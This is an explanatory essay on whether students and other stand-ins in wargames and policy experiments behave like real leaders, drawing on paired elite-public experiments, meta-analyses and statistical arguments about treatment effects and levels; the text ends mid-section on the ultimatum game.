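# Whether players in strategic simulations behave like the leaders they represent

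## Who plays, whom they stand for, and what a match would mean

A strategic simulation is an exercise in which people make decisions for states, companies or other organisations in an invented situation. Governments, armed forces, universities and research groups use them to teach, rehearse plans or explore how a crisis might unfold. For example, a graduate student might play the President of the United States. A facilitator tells her that a rival navy has closed a strait and that two merchant ships are on fire. Classmates playing the Secretary of State and the Secretary of Defense give her conflicting advice. Shortly before time runs out, she orders a strike on a missile battery, and a note-taker records that the President chose to strike. This is evidence about presidents only to the extent that her decision resembles one a president would make, and researchers disagree about how close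 the resemblance is.

Students sometimes play national leaders. In a crisis simulation at Indiana University that the Indiana Daily Student (2025) visited, a third-year undergraduate played the president and a second-year played the National Security Adviser. This is fine for teaching. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks distinguishes games that educate and train from games that answer a question, and only the second kind needs players who resemble the people they represent. But one game often serves both purposes. In 2026, the Schar Strategic Gaming Project at George Mason University ran a game about a Chinese assault on Taiwan both to teach graduate students and to test how such a conflict might escalate.

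### Formats

A wargame is a strategic simulation of conflict or crisis in which the players' decisions shape what happens next. For example, if one team blockades a port, the other has to deal with the blockade. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022), as reported in *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022), gives a broader definition that requires human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from the players' actions. This definition would include a game about a natural disaster or a business deal. A tabletop exercise is a shorter, looser discussion in which a facilitator leads participants through a scenario. A decision experiment leaves out most of these elements. Each participant reads about a situation, usually alone, and picks an option. The researcher randomly varies one feature of the text and compares the answers.

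Researchers can also build an experiment into a game. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented state in a crisis with a nuclear rival. Some teams could hack the rival's nuclear command system, some had a weakness in their own, some had both and some had neither. Schneider and colleagues chose a game because real decisions of this kind are rare and highly classified.

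### Why the leaders are absent

Anderson (2022), who held senior policy posts at the Pentagon from 2018 to 2020, writes in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that most civilian national security leaders rarely or never take part in strategic-level simulations because they always have too much other work. A colonel or someone more junior often plays their role instead. Senior leaders are also not keen to play, according to War Room's *Wargaming for Catastrophe*.

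Secrecy also discourages leaders from playing, since honest play would reveal their intentions. The Star Tribune observed that heads of nuclear states have always hidden them, because deterrence would collapse if an adversary knew that it could attack without reprisal. Even if leaders were willing, there would be too few of them. The United States has one president at a time and a handful of principals (the cabinet-level members of the body that advises the President), far fewer than 580 players.

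In some exceptions, a few of them important, leaders and senior officials have taken part themselves. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) draws on declassified records of Cold War wargames that included senior US officials. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, John Vessey, were lead players in a 1983 game called Proud Prophet, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. Anderson points to Vladimir Putin, who by his press secretary's account personally launched four ballistic missiles in a 2017 exercise. That was practice in command and control, so it probably reveals little about what he would choose in a crisis. The US Congress has since required two senior defence officials, one of them civilian, to join an annual nuclear exercise for a decade, but has only encouraged White House staff to attend.

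More often, a leader's role goes to a retired official, a serving officer some ranks below the role, a think-tank analyst, an academic or a student. The player pool is the group of people from which a game or series of games draws its players. Researchers use "elites" for people who hold or have held a post with real decision power, such as legislators, senior officials, officers or chief executives, and "convenience sample" for a group chosen because it was easy to reach, such as a seminar class or online volunteers.

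### Two ways to miss

A graduate student playing a president may fail to match the president's behavior because she has never run for office, acted on an intelligence report that turned out to be false, or sent anyone into combat. A player with relevant experience can also fail if they cannot portray someone unlike themselves.

IVY LEAGUE 82, a secret rehearsal of nuclear war in March 1982, shows the difference between representing a kind of leader and representing a particular one. *Presidential Letter to William P Rogers on Exercise Participation* (North, 1982), a White House memorandum, records that Rogers had agreed to serve as "surrogate President". As a former Secretary of State, he was about as close to the right kind of person as an organiser could hope to find. Ronald Reagan himself sat in on some sessions. The National Security Archive reports that before Reagan took office, his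 top advisers had wondered whether he would order nuclear retaliation at all, given how much he loathed the weapons. Rogers's cabinet experience could not help him answer that question. At most, his choices were evidence of what someone of presidential calibre might do, which is weaker than evidence about Reagan, but most simulations can aim for no more.

Foreign leaders are even harder to portray. An American official who plays the head of the Chinese government has plenty of experience in government, but nearly all of it is in the American government. Tecott agrees with Lin-Greenberg and colleagues that it is a serious challenge to represent how adversaries think confidently enough to draw inferences.

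The usual advice is about recruitment. The Hoover Institution's PolicyEd recommends that games meant to answer questions use players whose expertise and demographics mirror those of real decision-makers. Penn State's *National security law simulation takes students inside war room* describes a partial match. In its simulated National Security Council, a former assistant secretary of defense and a retired admiral shared the role of President, while students took the other seats. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues list as an advantage of wargames that elite players resemble actual decision-makers more closely than typical survey samples do, but Tecott notes that they offer this as a proposition for others to test. A game also has lower stakes than a crisis, which would affect even real officials playing it.

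### Levels and treatment effects

Suppose that a researcher asks students and officials whether they would support a strike on a suspected weapons site. Half of each group, chosen at random, also reads a new piece of information about the site. The figures are invented:

| Group | Support without the information | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Officials | 30% | 40% | +10 points |

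A level is how often people make a given choice, here supporting the strike. A treatment effect is how much that level shifts when one feature of the situation changes, here the information. The two groups have the same treatment effect but very different levels. The students' answers are therefore good evidence that the information raises support by ten points, but bad evidence that officials would back a strike, since most officials oppose it with or without the information.

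Representativeness, the degree to which players' decisions match those of the people they stand for, can therefore hold for treatment effects and fail for levels. Calling a player pool "representative" is not much use unless the claim specifies which of the two it covers. The distinction matters a good deal for wargames, because an organiser who runs one scenario a few times, with no comparison condition, learns only levels, such as how many teams struck or how many signed the agreement.

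How can two groups so far apart react identically? Sort the people in each group into types by some trait, such as experience or temperament. Then:

treatment effect in a group = sum over types of (share of that type in the group) × (effect on that type)

When students and officials differ on some trait, a treatment effect measured on students is misleading about officials only if the trait changes the effect. Suppose the trait is having once acted on intelligence that proved wrong. People with that history distrust the new information, so it raises their support by only 2 points, compared with 12 for everyone else. If 5 percent of the students have the history, the average effect among students is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 12, or 11.5 points. If 80 percent of the officials have it, the average effect among officials is 0.80 × 2 + 0.20 × 12, or 4 points. The effect among students is then almost three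 times the effect among officials. But if the information raised support by 10 points whether or not people had that history, the average effect would be 10 points in both groups, even though few students had the experience.

The same arithmetic applies to levels, with each type's level in place of its effect. Levels are more fragile than effects because a hawkish pool will almost certainly strike more often than a dovish one, but may react no differently to a new piece of intelligence.

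A group's starting level of support can limit how much that support changes. If 97 percent of the group already supports a strike, no information can raise support by ten points. The formula also describes people who answer separately, whereas players in a wargame argue within teams and teams react to one another. One unusually aggressive player might therefore change everyone's decisions, and an average over types would miss this effect.

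### The argument about students

Researchers worried about relying on student participants well before the current interest in wargames. In 1986 the psychologist David Sears published *College Sophomores in the Laboratory*, which questioned how reliance on college students, a "narrow data base", had affected social psychology's picture of human nature. He argued that students have less settled attitudes than older adults and are easier to persuade. If people with unsettled opinions change their minds more when they hear an argument, experiments on students will overstate how much arguments sway people in general.

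The best-known reply is by the political scientists Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, a chapter published in 2011. They point out that Sears's case was conceptual and that he gave no data showing that students had misled anyone. (Data came later, in a comparison by Peterson covering an estimated 650,000 student and non-student subjects, which the Association for Psychological Science describes as the first dent in the armour of student samples.) Druckman and Kam then simulate Sears's own example.

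They start with a persuasive message that has the same effect, 4 units, on everybody. Samples of students, party convention delegates and randomly chosen members of the public all give the correct estimate on average. Next they let the effect depend on how settled a person's attitude is, from 5 units for the least settled to zero for the most settled. Their imaginary students are 90 percent least settled and 10 percent most settled, and the delegates are the reverse. The average effect is then 4.5 units among students, 2.5 in the random sample and 0.5 among delegates. An analyst who had only the students would overstate the effect on the public by 80 percent.

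Druckman and Kam do not think this rules out student samples. If an analyst suspects that the effect depends on how settled people's attitudes are, and measures this, she can estimate the effect separately for people at each end of the scale. All three samples then give the correct answer on average, even the simulated student sample, in which only 20 of 200 people had settled attitudes. Druckman and Kam also found in 2006 survey data that American students were much like other adults in partisanship, ideology and social trust, but differed in political knowledge and churchgoing. They conclude that the burden of proof should lie with critics, who should name the trait that is supposed to change the effect. They also argue that the sample gets too much attention, since an experiment's setting and timing can distort its results as badly as the choice of participants can.

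This seems right as a defence of experiments, but it applies only to treatment effects, so it does less to justify having a student play the President than one might hope. Druckman and Kam accept that a student sample would be the wrong tool for describing the public's average attitudes, and Basil, in *Student Samples in Research*, calls descriptive studies that use students to draw conclusions about a population likely problematic. The reassuring survey comparison is with the general public, whom presidents do not much resemble. The statistical repair also needs at least a few people in the sample who have the trait in question. Twenty in 200 is enough, but a class of graduate students typically contains nobody who has run a government department, let alone a country. If holding high office itself changes how people react to a crisis, no analysis of the students' answers will reveal it.

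The direct way to test whether players behave like leaders is a paired experiment, which runs the same randomised experiment on an elite sample and a non-elite one. One view is that the two groups will react in much the same way, so ordinary players suffice, at least for treatment effects. The main evidence for this is Joshua Kertzer's meta-analysis of paired experiments. A second view is that people who have held power weigh risks, advice and reputation differently, so the effects themselves will differ between the groups. A third possibility is that the assigned role matters more than the person. In that case the graduate student would decide differently as President than as the rival admiral, and a retired general in either seat would decide much as she did. These views also imply different readings of a game on advanced AI in which most players already regard the technology as a possible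 source of catastrophe. If the role matters more than the person, the players' outlook should have little effect on the results.

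## The case that ordinary players are good enough

The main evidence that ordinary participants can stand in for elites comes from Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, a 2022 article in the American Journal of Political Science, he collected paired experiments from 26 studies and counted how often elites responded to a treatment differently from everyone else. In most cases he detected no difference. He also compared the foreign policy opinions of leaders and the public over four decades, and found that much of the gap disappeared when he allowed for demographics. On this view, leaders are for many purposes much like members of the public with the same age, education and income. If that is right, an organiser who cannot get officials to play loses less than one might think by using ordinary players.

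Kertzer's elites included current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers, according to Guntermann and Lenz's (2022) *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. Each elite sample was paired with either a sample of the general public or a convenience sample.

### Comparing two treatment effects

In a more recent paired experiment, reported in *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, Peez asked 253 US executive staffers and 1,004 members of the US public whether they supported increasing sanctions on Russia. The experiment took place in the winter of 2022–23, the first of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Randomly chosen people in each group first read that 80 percent of the public wanted more sanctions. Among those who did not see the polling, 68.0 percent of staffers and 54.8 percent of the public supported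 an increase. The polling raised support by 8.3 points among staffers and 15.6 points among the public.

So the public's treatment effect was 7.3 points larger. But both effects are estimates from samples, and each has a standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces. To find out whether the two effects really differ, a researcher has to combine the two errors:

standard error of the difference = √(standard error among elites² + standard error among the public²)

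If half of each sample saw the polling, the standard errors are roughly 5.6 points for the staffers, 3.0 for the public and 6.4 for the difference. The 95 percent range for the true difference therefore runs from about 20 points in one direction to 5 in the other. On this rough calculation the difference is not statistically significant, and chance could easily have produced it even if staffers and the public reacted identically. Peez describes the public as "far more responsive", which these figures alone don't justify. The evidence for the 13-point gap in starting levels is much stronger, because that gap is nearly three times its standard error.

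The only proper way to test whether polls sway the public more than officials is to test the difference between the two effects. The effect among the public is clearly significant, at about five times its standard error, while the effect among staffers is not, at only one and a half times. This doesn't show that polls leave officials unmoved, since the staffers' effect is uncertain mainly because there were so few staffers. Recruiting more members of the public wouldn't help much. Even with an unlimited number of them, the standard error of the difference would still be 5.6 points.

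### Correcting for 162 tests

Kertzer made this comparison for 162 treatments. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. So even if elites and the public had responded identically to every treatment, about eight of the comparisons would have shown a significant difference by chance.

Kertzer used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to deal with this. It ranks the comparisons from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the groups really respond alike. The threshold is 0.05 × 1/162, or about 0.0003, for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/162 for the second smallest, and so on. The researcher finds the last comparison that falls below its threshold, and counts it and every comparison ranked before it as significant. This is meant to ensure that, on average,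 no more than 5 percent of the differences counted as significant are false alarms.

Elites differed significantly from the other sample in 39 of the 162 comparisons (24 percent) before the correction and in 19 (11.7 percent) after it. Kertzer's claim that the effects did not differ significantly 88 percent of the time is based on the corrected figure.

The correction makes the case for ordinary players look somewhat stronger, because a stricter standard removes real differences along with false ones. A sceptic might therefore prefer the 24 percent figure, but even then about three-quarters of comparisons showed no significant difference. That would be surprising if years in office transformed how people make decisions.

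### Who elites are

Kertzer's second analysis compares the two groups' attitudes outside experiments. He used 12 waves of surveys from 1975 to 2018, in which 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the American public answered 1,504 matched questions. For each wave, he calculated how closely the two groups' attitudes tracked each other from issue to issue. A correlation of 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step, and 0 that they were unrelated. The raw correlations ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic differences, they ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986.

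To see how such an adjustment can close a gap, suppose that 70 percent of graduates and 40 percent of non-graduates support a foreign aid programme, among both leaders and the public. If all the leaders are graduates, 70 percent of them support the programme. If a third of the public are graduates, 50 percent of the public support it. This 20-point gap comes entirely from the difference in education and disappears when we compare leaders only with graduates in the public, though it could be mistaken for an effect of expertise. Kertzer infers that a good deal of the real gap also comes from the kind of people who become elites, and much less from what they learn on the job.

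Peez's experiment fits this reading. When Peez matched the staffers with "elite-like" citizens, the gaps in support for sanctions and in response to polling both shrank.

Even if Kertzer is right about the cause, the gap still matters to someone filling seats in a game. In the aid example, an organiser who seats ordinary members of the public will get a team that is evenly split on the programme, while the leaders they represent mostly favour it. A survey researcher can correct for this afterwards by reweighting thousands of answers, but an organiser with six players and one team decision can't. The organiser can instead recruit people who resemble leaders demographically, which is much easier than recruiting leaders. Graduate students are a partial match at best, since they have the education but are typically decades too young.

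Demographic differences explain only a small part of some gaps between elites and the public. For example, Weakliem (2023) found that elites have consistently rated reducing illegal immigration as a less important foreign policy goal than the public has. Weakliem also found that the parties were further apart among elites than among the public, so on this issue it matters which elites one has in mind.

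A high correlation also doesn't show that leaders and the public are equally willing to use force. If leaders were 20 points less willing than the public in every situation surveyed, the correlation between the groups would be 1. A game played by members of the public would rank the situations correctly, from most to least likely to end in force, but greatly overstate the use of force in all of them.

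### Most of the treatments moved nobody

Guntermann and Lenz, political scientists at Berkeley, registered their plan in advance and then reexamined the experiments behind Kertzer's first analysis. They removed 23 of the 162 treatments as unsuitable. Twelve of these came from a single study of newspaper op-eds, in which researchers had measured opinions on issues the op-eds did not discuss and expected no effect. Others concerned outcomes that were not political, such as what people thought of a questionnaire. Of the remaining 139 comparisons, 16 (again about 12 percent) showed a significant difference after correction.

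Guntermann and Lenz next merged near-duplicate comparisons from the same study, which gets more statistical power from small samples. Of the 90 estimates that remained, 21 (23 percent) showed a significant difference after correction, twice Kertzer's figure. They still judge that his result holds, because most comparisons show no difference and the average gap, weighted by precision, hardly changes. They add that a few very large studies with effects near zero dominate that weighted average.

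Further checks gave similar results. In experiments conducted with elites in person, where a staff member is less likely to have filled in the form, 10 of 52 estimates differed. In experiments with more than 50 elite participants, 18 of 69 did. When Guntermann and Lenz left out treatments that test well-known psychological biases, which they expected to affect everybody, the share that differed rose from 23 to 30 percent. Part of the similarity in Kertzer's collection may therefore arise because researchers often tested things on which nobody expected elites to be different.

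A bigger problem was that very few of the treatments had a detectable effect on either group. The effect was significant for 28 treatments in the public sample and 30 in the elite sample.

Two groups can show similar treatment effects simply because neither noticed the treatment. Suppose an experiment tests whether generals and students respond differently to a warning about faulty intelligence, but the warning comes at the end of a long paragraph and nobody reads that far. The treatment effect will be about zero in both groups. This match doesn't show whether generals and students think alike, because if everyone had read the warning, the generals might have reacted strongly and the students not at all.

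The usual safeguard is a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants took in the treatment. Guntermann and Lenz found only 13 treatments with a reported check, which they rightly say is too few to conclude much. Six of those 13 showed a significant difference between elites and the public. Small samples can also hide real effects. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has a statistical power of 11 percent, which means it would miss a real effect almost nine times in ten.

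They then looked separately at the treatments that seemed to work. After correction, the groups differed in 12 of the 28 comparisons where the public sample showed a significant effect, and in 19 of the 30 where the elite sample did. They differed in only 7 percent of comparisons when neither group showed a significant effect, but in 63 percent when both did. Some of the differences concern important subjects. In one experiment by Steven Rosenzweig, members of the public expected voters to punish candidates who support political violence, while elites, if anything, thought that violence might help.

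One could read these numbers as a refutation of Kertzer, but that would go too far, because picking out the significant effects tends to exaggerate differences. Suppose that a treatment raises support by exactly 5 points in both groups, and that the samples are the size of Peez's. The estimate for elites has to reach about 11 points before it counts as significant, so whenever it does, it is more than double the truth. The estimate for the public will usually be close to 5, and the groups will seem to differ. Among the cases that pass this filter, about one in six will show a significant difference between the groups, compared with one in twenty if nobody had filtered the results. If the treatment has no effect on anyone, the share rises to more than half. (These are uncorrected figures. The correction would lower them.)

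This probably doesn't explain everything. If none of the 162 treatments had worked on elites, about eight would still have appeared to work by chance, and Guntermann and Lenz found 30. At least some of these effects must be real, and it would be odd if all the differences that go with them were flukes. Elites probably respond differently to more than 12 percent of the treatments that work, but fewer than 63 percent. That range is uncomfortably wide, and Guntermann and Lenz think only more experiments with effective treatments will narrow it.

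Wargames are probably among the experimental treatments that have an effect. Someone reading a survey vignette may skim it in under a minute, but a player who has spent an afternoon in a simulated cabinet room is unlikely to miss that a rival can hack her country's nuclear command system. The experiments that found no effect are therefore a poor guide to wargames.

Guntermann and Lenz's other finding is more encouraging for ordinary players. They compared the average answers of elites and non-elites in the control groups, which had received no treatment, across the studies. The correlation was 0.87 without demographic adjustment, and 0.86 when they left out placebos and other doubtful cases. This is near the top of Kertzer's adjusted range, and it covers domestic politics as well as foreign policy. They note exceptions, including a 2006 experiment by Mintz and colleagues in which the two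 groups made very different decisions.

### Newer paired experiments

The largest recent test with real politicians is about domestic democracy. In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) tested whether politicians are more principled than voters about fair competition between parties. He ran five experiments on a total of 1,296 American state legislators and local officials and 2,016 members of the public.

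In the first three experiments, participants read about a proposal that would entrench whichever party held power. For example, a governor would appoint the whole committee that draws voting districts, replacing a bipartisan committee. Some participants, chosen at random, learned that their own party would benefit, while the rest did not know which party would. A person who judges the proposal on principle should give the same answer either way.

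Knowing that their own side would gain raised support by about 17 points among local officials, 12 among state legislators and 11 among the public. The effect was nearly the same for legislators and the public, and local officials were, if anything, more partisan than the people who elect them. But when Bram asked abstract questions about the rights of political minorities, politicians gave more principled answers than the public did. Someone who had only those answers would have expected politicians to behave better in the specific cases too.

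The levels of support were less alike. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), with 0.5 as neutral, average support rose from 0.34 to 0.46 among legislators when their party stood to gain, and from 0.44 to 0.56 among the public. Even with their own party in charge, the average legislator was slightly against these proposals, while the average member of the public was slightly in favour. Some of this difference may be due to the proposals themselves, since the public judged all four that Bram wrote and the legislators judged only the two about state government. But a game designer who used members of the public to find out whether a legislature would pass such a law could easily get the wrong answer, even with an almost exact measure of the effect of partisanship.

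Bram's other two experiments used a conjoint design, in which participants choose between two scenarios whose features the researcher sets at random. Each scenario combined the result of the 2024 elections, a change to election law and a change in the participant's pay. The public's choices would have been a good guide to what local officials wanted, but not to how strongly they wanted it. Officials were 57 points more likely to choose a scenario in which their party won the presidency and Congress, compared with 34 points for the public. A 20 percent pay cut made a scenario 25 points less attractive to the public, while officials were largely indifferent to their salaries, perhaps because many of them earn so little from the post. Both groups disliked a law banning all the other party's candidates, but among officials it reduced support for a scenario by only 20 points, much less than winning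 increased it.

These politicians also hold offices far below the presidency. The median local official in Bram's first sample came from a community of about 5,800 people, and only 3.7 percent of the officials invited completed the survey.

Foreign policy professionals show a similar pattern. Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, gave the same conjoint experiment to 985 members of the American public and 147 State Department employees recruited through LinkedIn advertisements. Participants saw pairs of invented countries and chose the one against which military action would be more justified. The countries varied in six ways, including their political system, whether they were US allies and how much they traded with the United States.

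State Department employees and the public were both more reluctant to strike democracies and allies, and most of their other preferences also matched in direction. But almost all the effects were considerably larger among the State Department employees, and the differences taken together were far too large to be due to chance. The employees were also less willing to strike a country that traded heavily with the United States. Oddly, the public was more willing to strike countries with strong armed forces, which Scholten and Zhirkov leave unexplained.

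Their explanation for the gap on democracies partly supports Kertzer. Within the public sample, graduates and people low in ethnocentrism (roughly, the tendency to favour one's own cultural group) were more reluctant than others to strike a democracy. All the State Department employees had been to college, compared with 46 percent of the public, and they scored a point lower on a seven-point scale of ethnocentrism. So some of the gap may reflect who joins the State Department rather than professional judgement. The sample of professionals was too small to show how much of the gap would remain after accounting for these differences.

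A game may be able to close gaps between ordinary players and leaders that come from differences in knowledge. Logan (2025) argues in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* that elites and the public differ on nuclear weapons partly because most people know little about the subject and rarely think about it. People who have just spent a day in a nuclear crisis game have thought about it, and a decent briefing can supply some of the knowledge. If Logan is right, they should be better stand-ins for leaders than people who answer a survey without preparation.

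Research on legislators also supports the use of ordinary players. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) attributes legislators' informed votes to the institutions and procedures around them, and finds no sign that they start out with more policy expertise than the public or learn any faster. A student could then play a senator passably, provided that the game also supplies what a senator gets from hearings, staff and colleagues, but many games supply only a two-page briefing.

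Real leaders also hold mistaken beliefs that a stand-in may not share. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, and found that elites consistently think the public is more isolationist than it is. A president with this belief might hold back from sending help abroad for fear of a backlash that would never come. A student with a more accurate picture of public opinion would send the help, and in that respect would be a worse stand-in for the president.

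## The case that officials and executives decide differently

Students who play presidents have usually never negotiated for a living, taken the blame for a failed policy, or spent years watching the same rival respond to their moves. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013), in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, argue that such experience changes how people make decisions. They want researchers to study elites directly when possible and adjust for known differences when it isn't. Their evidence comes mostly from psychology and economics and covers doctors, chess players, airline pilots and football executives as well as business and government.

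### What experience might change

People in high office could differ from students because the job taught them something, because they trained for it, or because only certain people reach it. Careers in diplomacy, for example, may favour people who are willing to wait for rewards. If patience is the only difference, someone organising a game can recruit patient students to play diplomats. That won't work if twenty years of negotiating teaches diplomats things that no short test measures.

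Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor surveyed research on 18 traits that might affect political decisions. For most of these traits, they found no evidence on whether experience matters. The table shows the main traits for which they did find evidence, and how each would probably affect cooperation in a game.

| Trait | What experience may do | Probable effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Increase the weight people put on later rewards | Raises it, if the gains from agreement come late |
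| Strategic reasoning | Help people think further ahead about how others will respond | Raises or lowers it, depending on the game |
| Trust | Increase it, at least towards fellow professionals | Raises it |
| Aversion to losses | Weaken it | Raises or lowers it, depending on who is winning |
| Confidence | Increase it beyond what the person's skill justifies | Lowers it |
| Rules of thumb | Help people pick a suitable one quickly, and drop it if it fails | Unclear |

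Strategic reasoning can make players more or less willing to cooperate, depending on the agreement. Suppose several countries are deciding whether to join a trade agreement that becomes more valuable as more of them join. A player who takes the others' decisions as given will consider only what her own country gains. A player who thinks ahead will notice that her signature also gives the others a reason to sign, which makes joining more attractive. But suppose the treaty limits pollution, and every country enjoys the cleaner air whether or not it has cut its own emissions. A player who thinks ahead will see that she can let the others make the cuts, and that they may be planning the same. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, point out that because students tend to be less strategic than elites, studies using students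 would underestimate leaders' willingness to cooperate in some situations and overestimate it in others.

Aversion to losses is similar. According to prospect theory, an influential account of how people handle risk, most people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. They play safe to protect what they have, but gamble when every option looks like a loss. So a student may be too cautious after capturing territory, and may escalate after losing it in the hope of getting it back. If experience weakens both habits, replacing the students with generals would make the winning side bolder and the losing side less likely to escalate.

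However, experts can be overconfident. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor cite studies in which football executives overestimated the players they had picked, and chess grandmasters overestimated how many moves they could recall. A leader who overrates her own side in the same way might refuse to back down from a fight she is likely to lose.

Because some traits push towards cooperation and others away from it, the theory makes no overall prediction about what happens when officials replace students. Almost any difference between the two groups would fit it. The theory is more useful as a list of traits to measure than as a reason to expect officials to be more cooperative or more aggressive.

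Experience also transfers poorly from one task to another. Expert Go players easily beat novices at Go, but they win only narrowly at gomoku, which uses the same board with different rules. A retired trade negotiator might likewise handle a naval crisis little better than a graduate student. In that case, her seniority would make the game look more realistic, but its results would not be much more accurate.

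Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor illustrate their theory with two crises over North Korea. In 2002, the United States confronted North Korea over evidence that it was secretly exploring uranium enrichment. In 2006, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. George W. Bush was president both times. Few of his senior officials had worked much on North Korea in 2002, but by 2006 most had been through the earlier crisis. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor argue that the inexperienced team of 2002 took a tougher line but was worse at convincing North Korea of its resolve.

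Many of the people were the same in both crises, so selection can't explain much of the change. But a lot else changed. By the second crisis, North Korea had a bomb and the United States was fighting in Iraq. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor reply that weariness with Iraq might explain why the administration became less belligerent but not why it negotiated more. That isn't very convincing, since a government that can't take on another war has an obvious reason to negotiate. They present the case as an illustration and not as a test, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

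### Officers and a terrorist threat

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) made the most direct early comparison in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*. They ran an experiment on a counterterrorism decision with military officers, then repeated it with students at an American public university. A sizeable minority of the students recommended doing nothing, whereas nearly all the officers wanted to act.

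Anyone who used the students to estimate how often a government would respond to a terrorist threat could be badly wrong. But the officers were not necessarily better stand-ins. Armed forces recruit and train people to act, and a president also hears from diplomats, lawyers and a finance ministry. If presidents are more reluctant than officers to use force, the students' choices might have been closer to a president's, even though the officers had far more relevant experience.

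### Negotiators and a trade treaty

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues studied both levels of behavior and treatment effects. They recruited 509 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 92 people from American government and business, including former members of Congress, senior trade negotiators and executives. The elites averaged 52 years of age and 21 years of experience.

All participants rated how likely they would be to join a trade agreement on their country's behalf. Joining was worth more if other countries also joined and kept to the terms. Some participants, chosen at random, read that an independent body would promptly punish any country that broke the rules. The rest read that the agreement had no formal means of punishment. Participants answered on a five-step scale, each step covering 20 percentage points.

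The researchers also measured patience and strategic reasoning. To measure patience, they had participants make 20 choices between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum in 60 days. To measure strategic reasoning, they had them play guessing games. In a typical one, everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the other players choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If the others have also worked this out, the best choice is 22. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to zero, but nearly everyone stops after a step or two. The number of steps a player takes measures their strategic reasoning.

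The elites were more patient than the students. They also thought more steps ahead, largely because so few of them picked numbers as if at random. Most elites still thought only one step ahead, so they were much less strategic than formal theories of international politics assume.

Both measures are imperfect evidence about character. A student short of rent money may take $100 early for reasons that have little to do with patience. The guessing game measures what players expect of their opponents as well as how well they reason. Someone who thinks the other players are choosing at random should pick 33, however clever she is. The elites knew they were playing other elites, and the students knew they were playing other students, so part of the gap may reflect the elites' higher opinion of their opponents.

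If we take the midpoint of each step on the scale, students put their chance of joining a treaty without enforcement at about 53 percent, compared with about 63 percent for elites. Enforcement raised the figure by about 5 points among students and by less than 2 points among elites.

The difference between enforcement's effects on elites and on students is not statistically significant. Its 95 percent range runs from an effect about 12 points smaller among elites to one about 5 points larger. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues write that, for elites, "enforcement significantly changed their views", but their figures don't support this. The estimated effect among elites alone is less than half its standard error, and the students, who outnumbered the elites by more than five to one, account for most of the effect in the combined sample. With only 92 elites, the experiment was too small to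 show whether enforcement encouraged them to join, discouraged them slightly or made no difference.

Strategic reasoning mattered more than enforcement. Students who thought at least two steps ahead were about 11 percentage points more likely to join than those who chose at random. Some of them explained that by joining, they would make joining more attractive to other countries, as the theory predicts. Patience did not noticeably affect whether students joined, although patient students wanted to invite more countries to the negotiations.

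Strategic reasoning had a similar effect among elites and students, so Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure students' strategic skill with a few guessing games and then reweight the student sample to resemble elites in that skill. This would be much cheaper than recruiting former members of Congress, but it would barely have helped in their own experiment.

A companion study provides the figures needed to check this. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, found that the share of people who thought one step ahead was 19.5 percentage points higher among elites than among students, and the share who thought at least two steps ahead was 9.3 points higher. In the treaty experiment, thinking one step ahead raised a student's chance of joining by 0.9 points, and thinking two or more steps ahead raised it by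 10.9 points. Reweighting the students would therefore raise their average by:

0.195 × 0.9 + 0.093 × 10.9 ≈ 1.2 points

Elites were keener than students to join the treaty by about 9 points, averaged over its two versions. Reweighting for strategic skill would close roughly an eighth of that gap, and also reweighting for patience would make little difference, so most of the gap had some other cause.

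One obvious explanation is that the sample included people who had built careers on international trade. People who negotiate trade agreements for a living probably think well of them. Students from a club for aspiring trade lawyers might have been just as keen, and elites from a protectionist wing of Congress much less so.

The recruitment method adds to this concern. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues recruited their elite sample through professional contacts and personal introductions, and almost 20 percent of the people they approached took part. They also sent the same invitation to congressional staff who worked on trade but didn't know their laboratory, and none responded. Officials who agree to help an academic they have met may well be more cooperative in general than those who ignore the invitation.

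The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to office. About 59 percent of the students were women, compared with 21 percent of the elites. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues report that age and sex do not affect their results, but adjusting for age is of limited use when hardly any of the students can have been near 52. Kertzer's comparison of foreign policy attitudes showed how much such differences can matter.

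### How a bargain fails

The ultimatum game is a simpler test of how elites bargain. A proposer offers a responder part of a $100 prize. They split the money that way if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if she refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, but people in many societies turn down offers below about $25.

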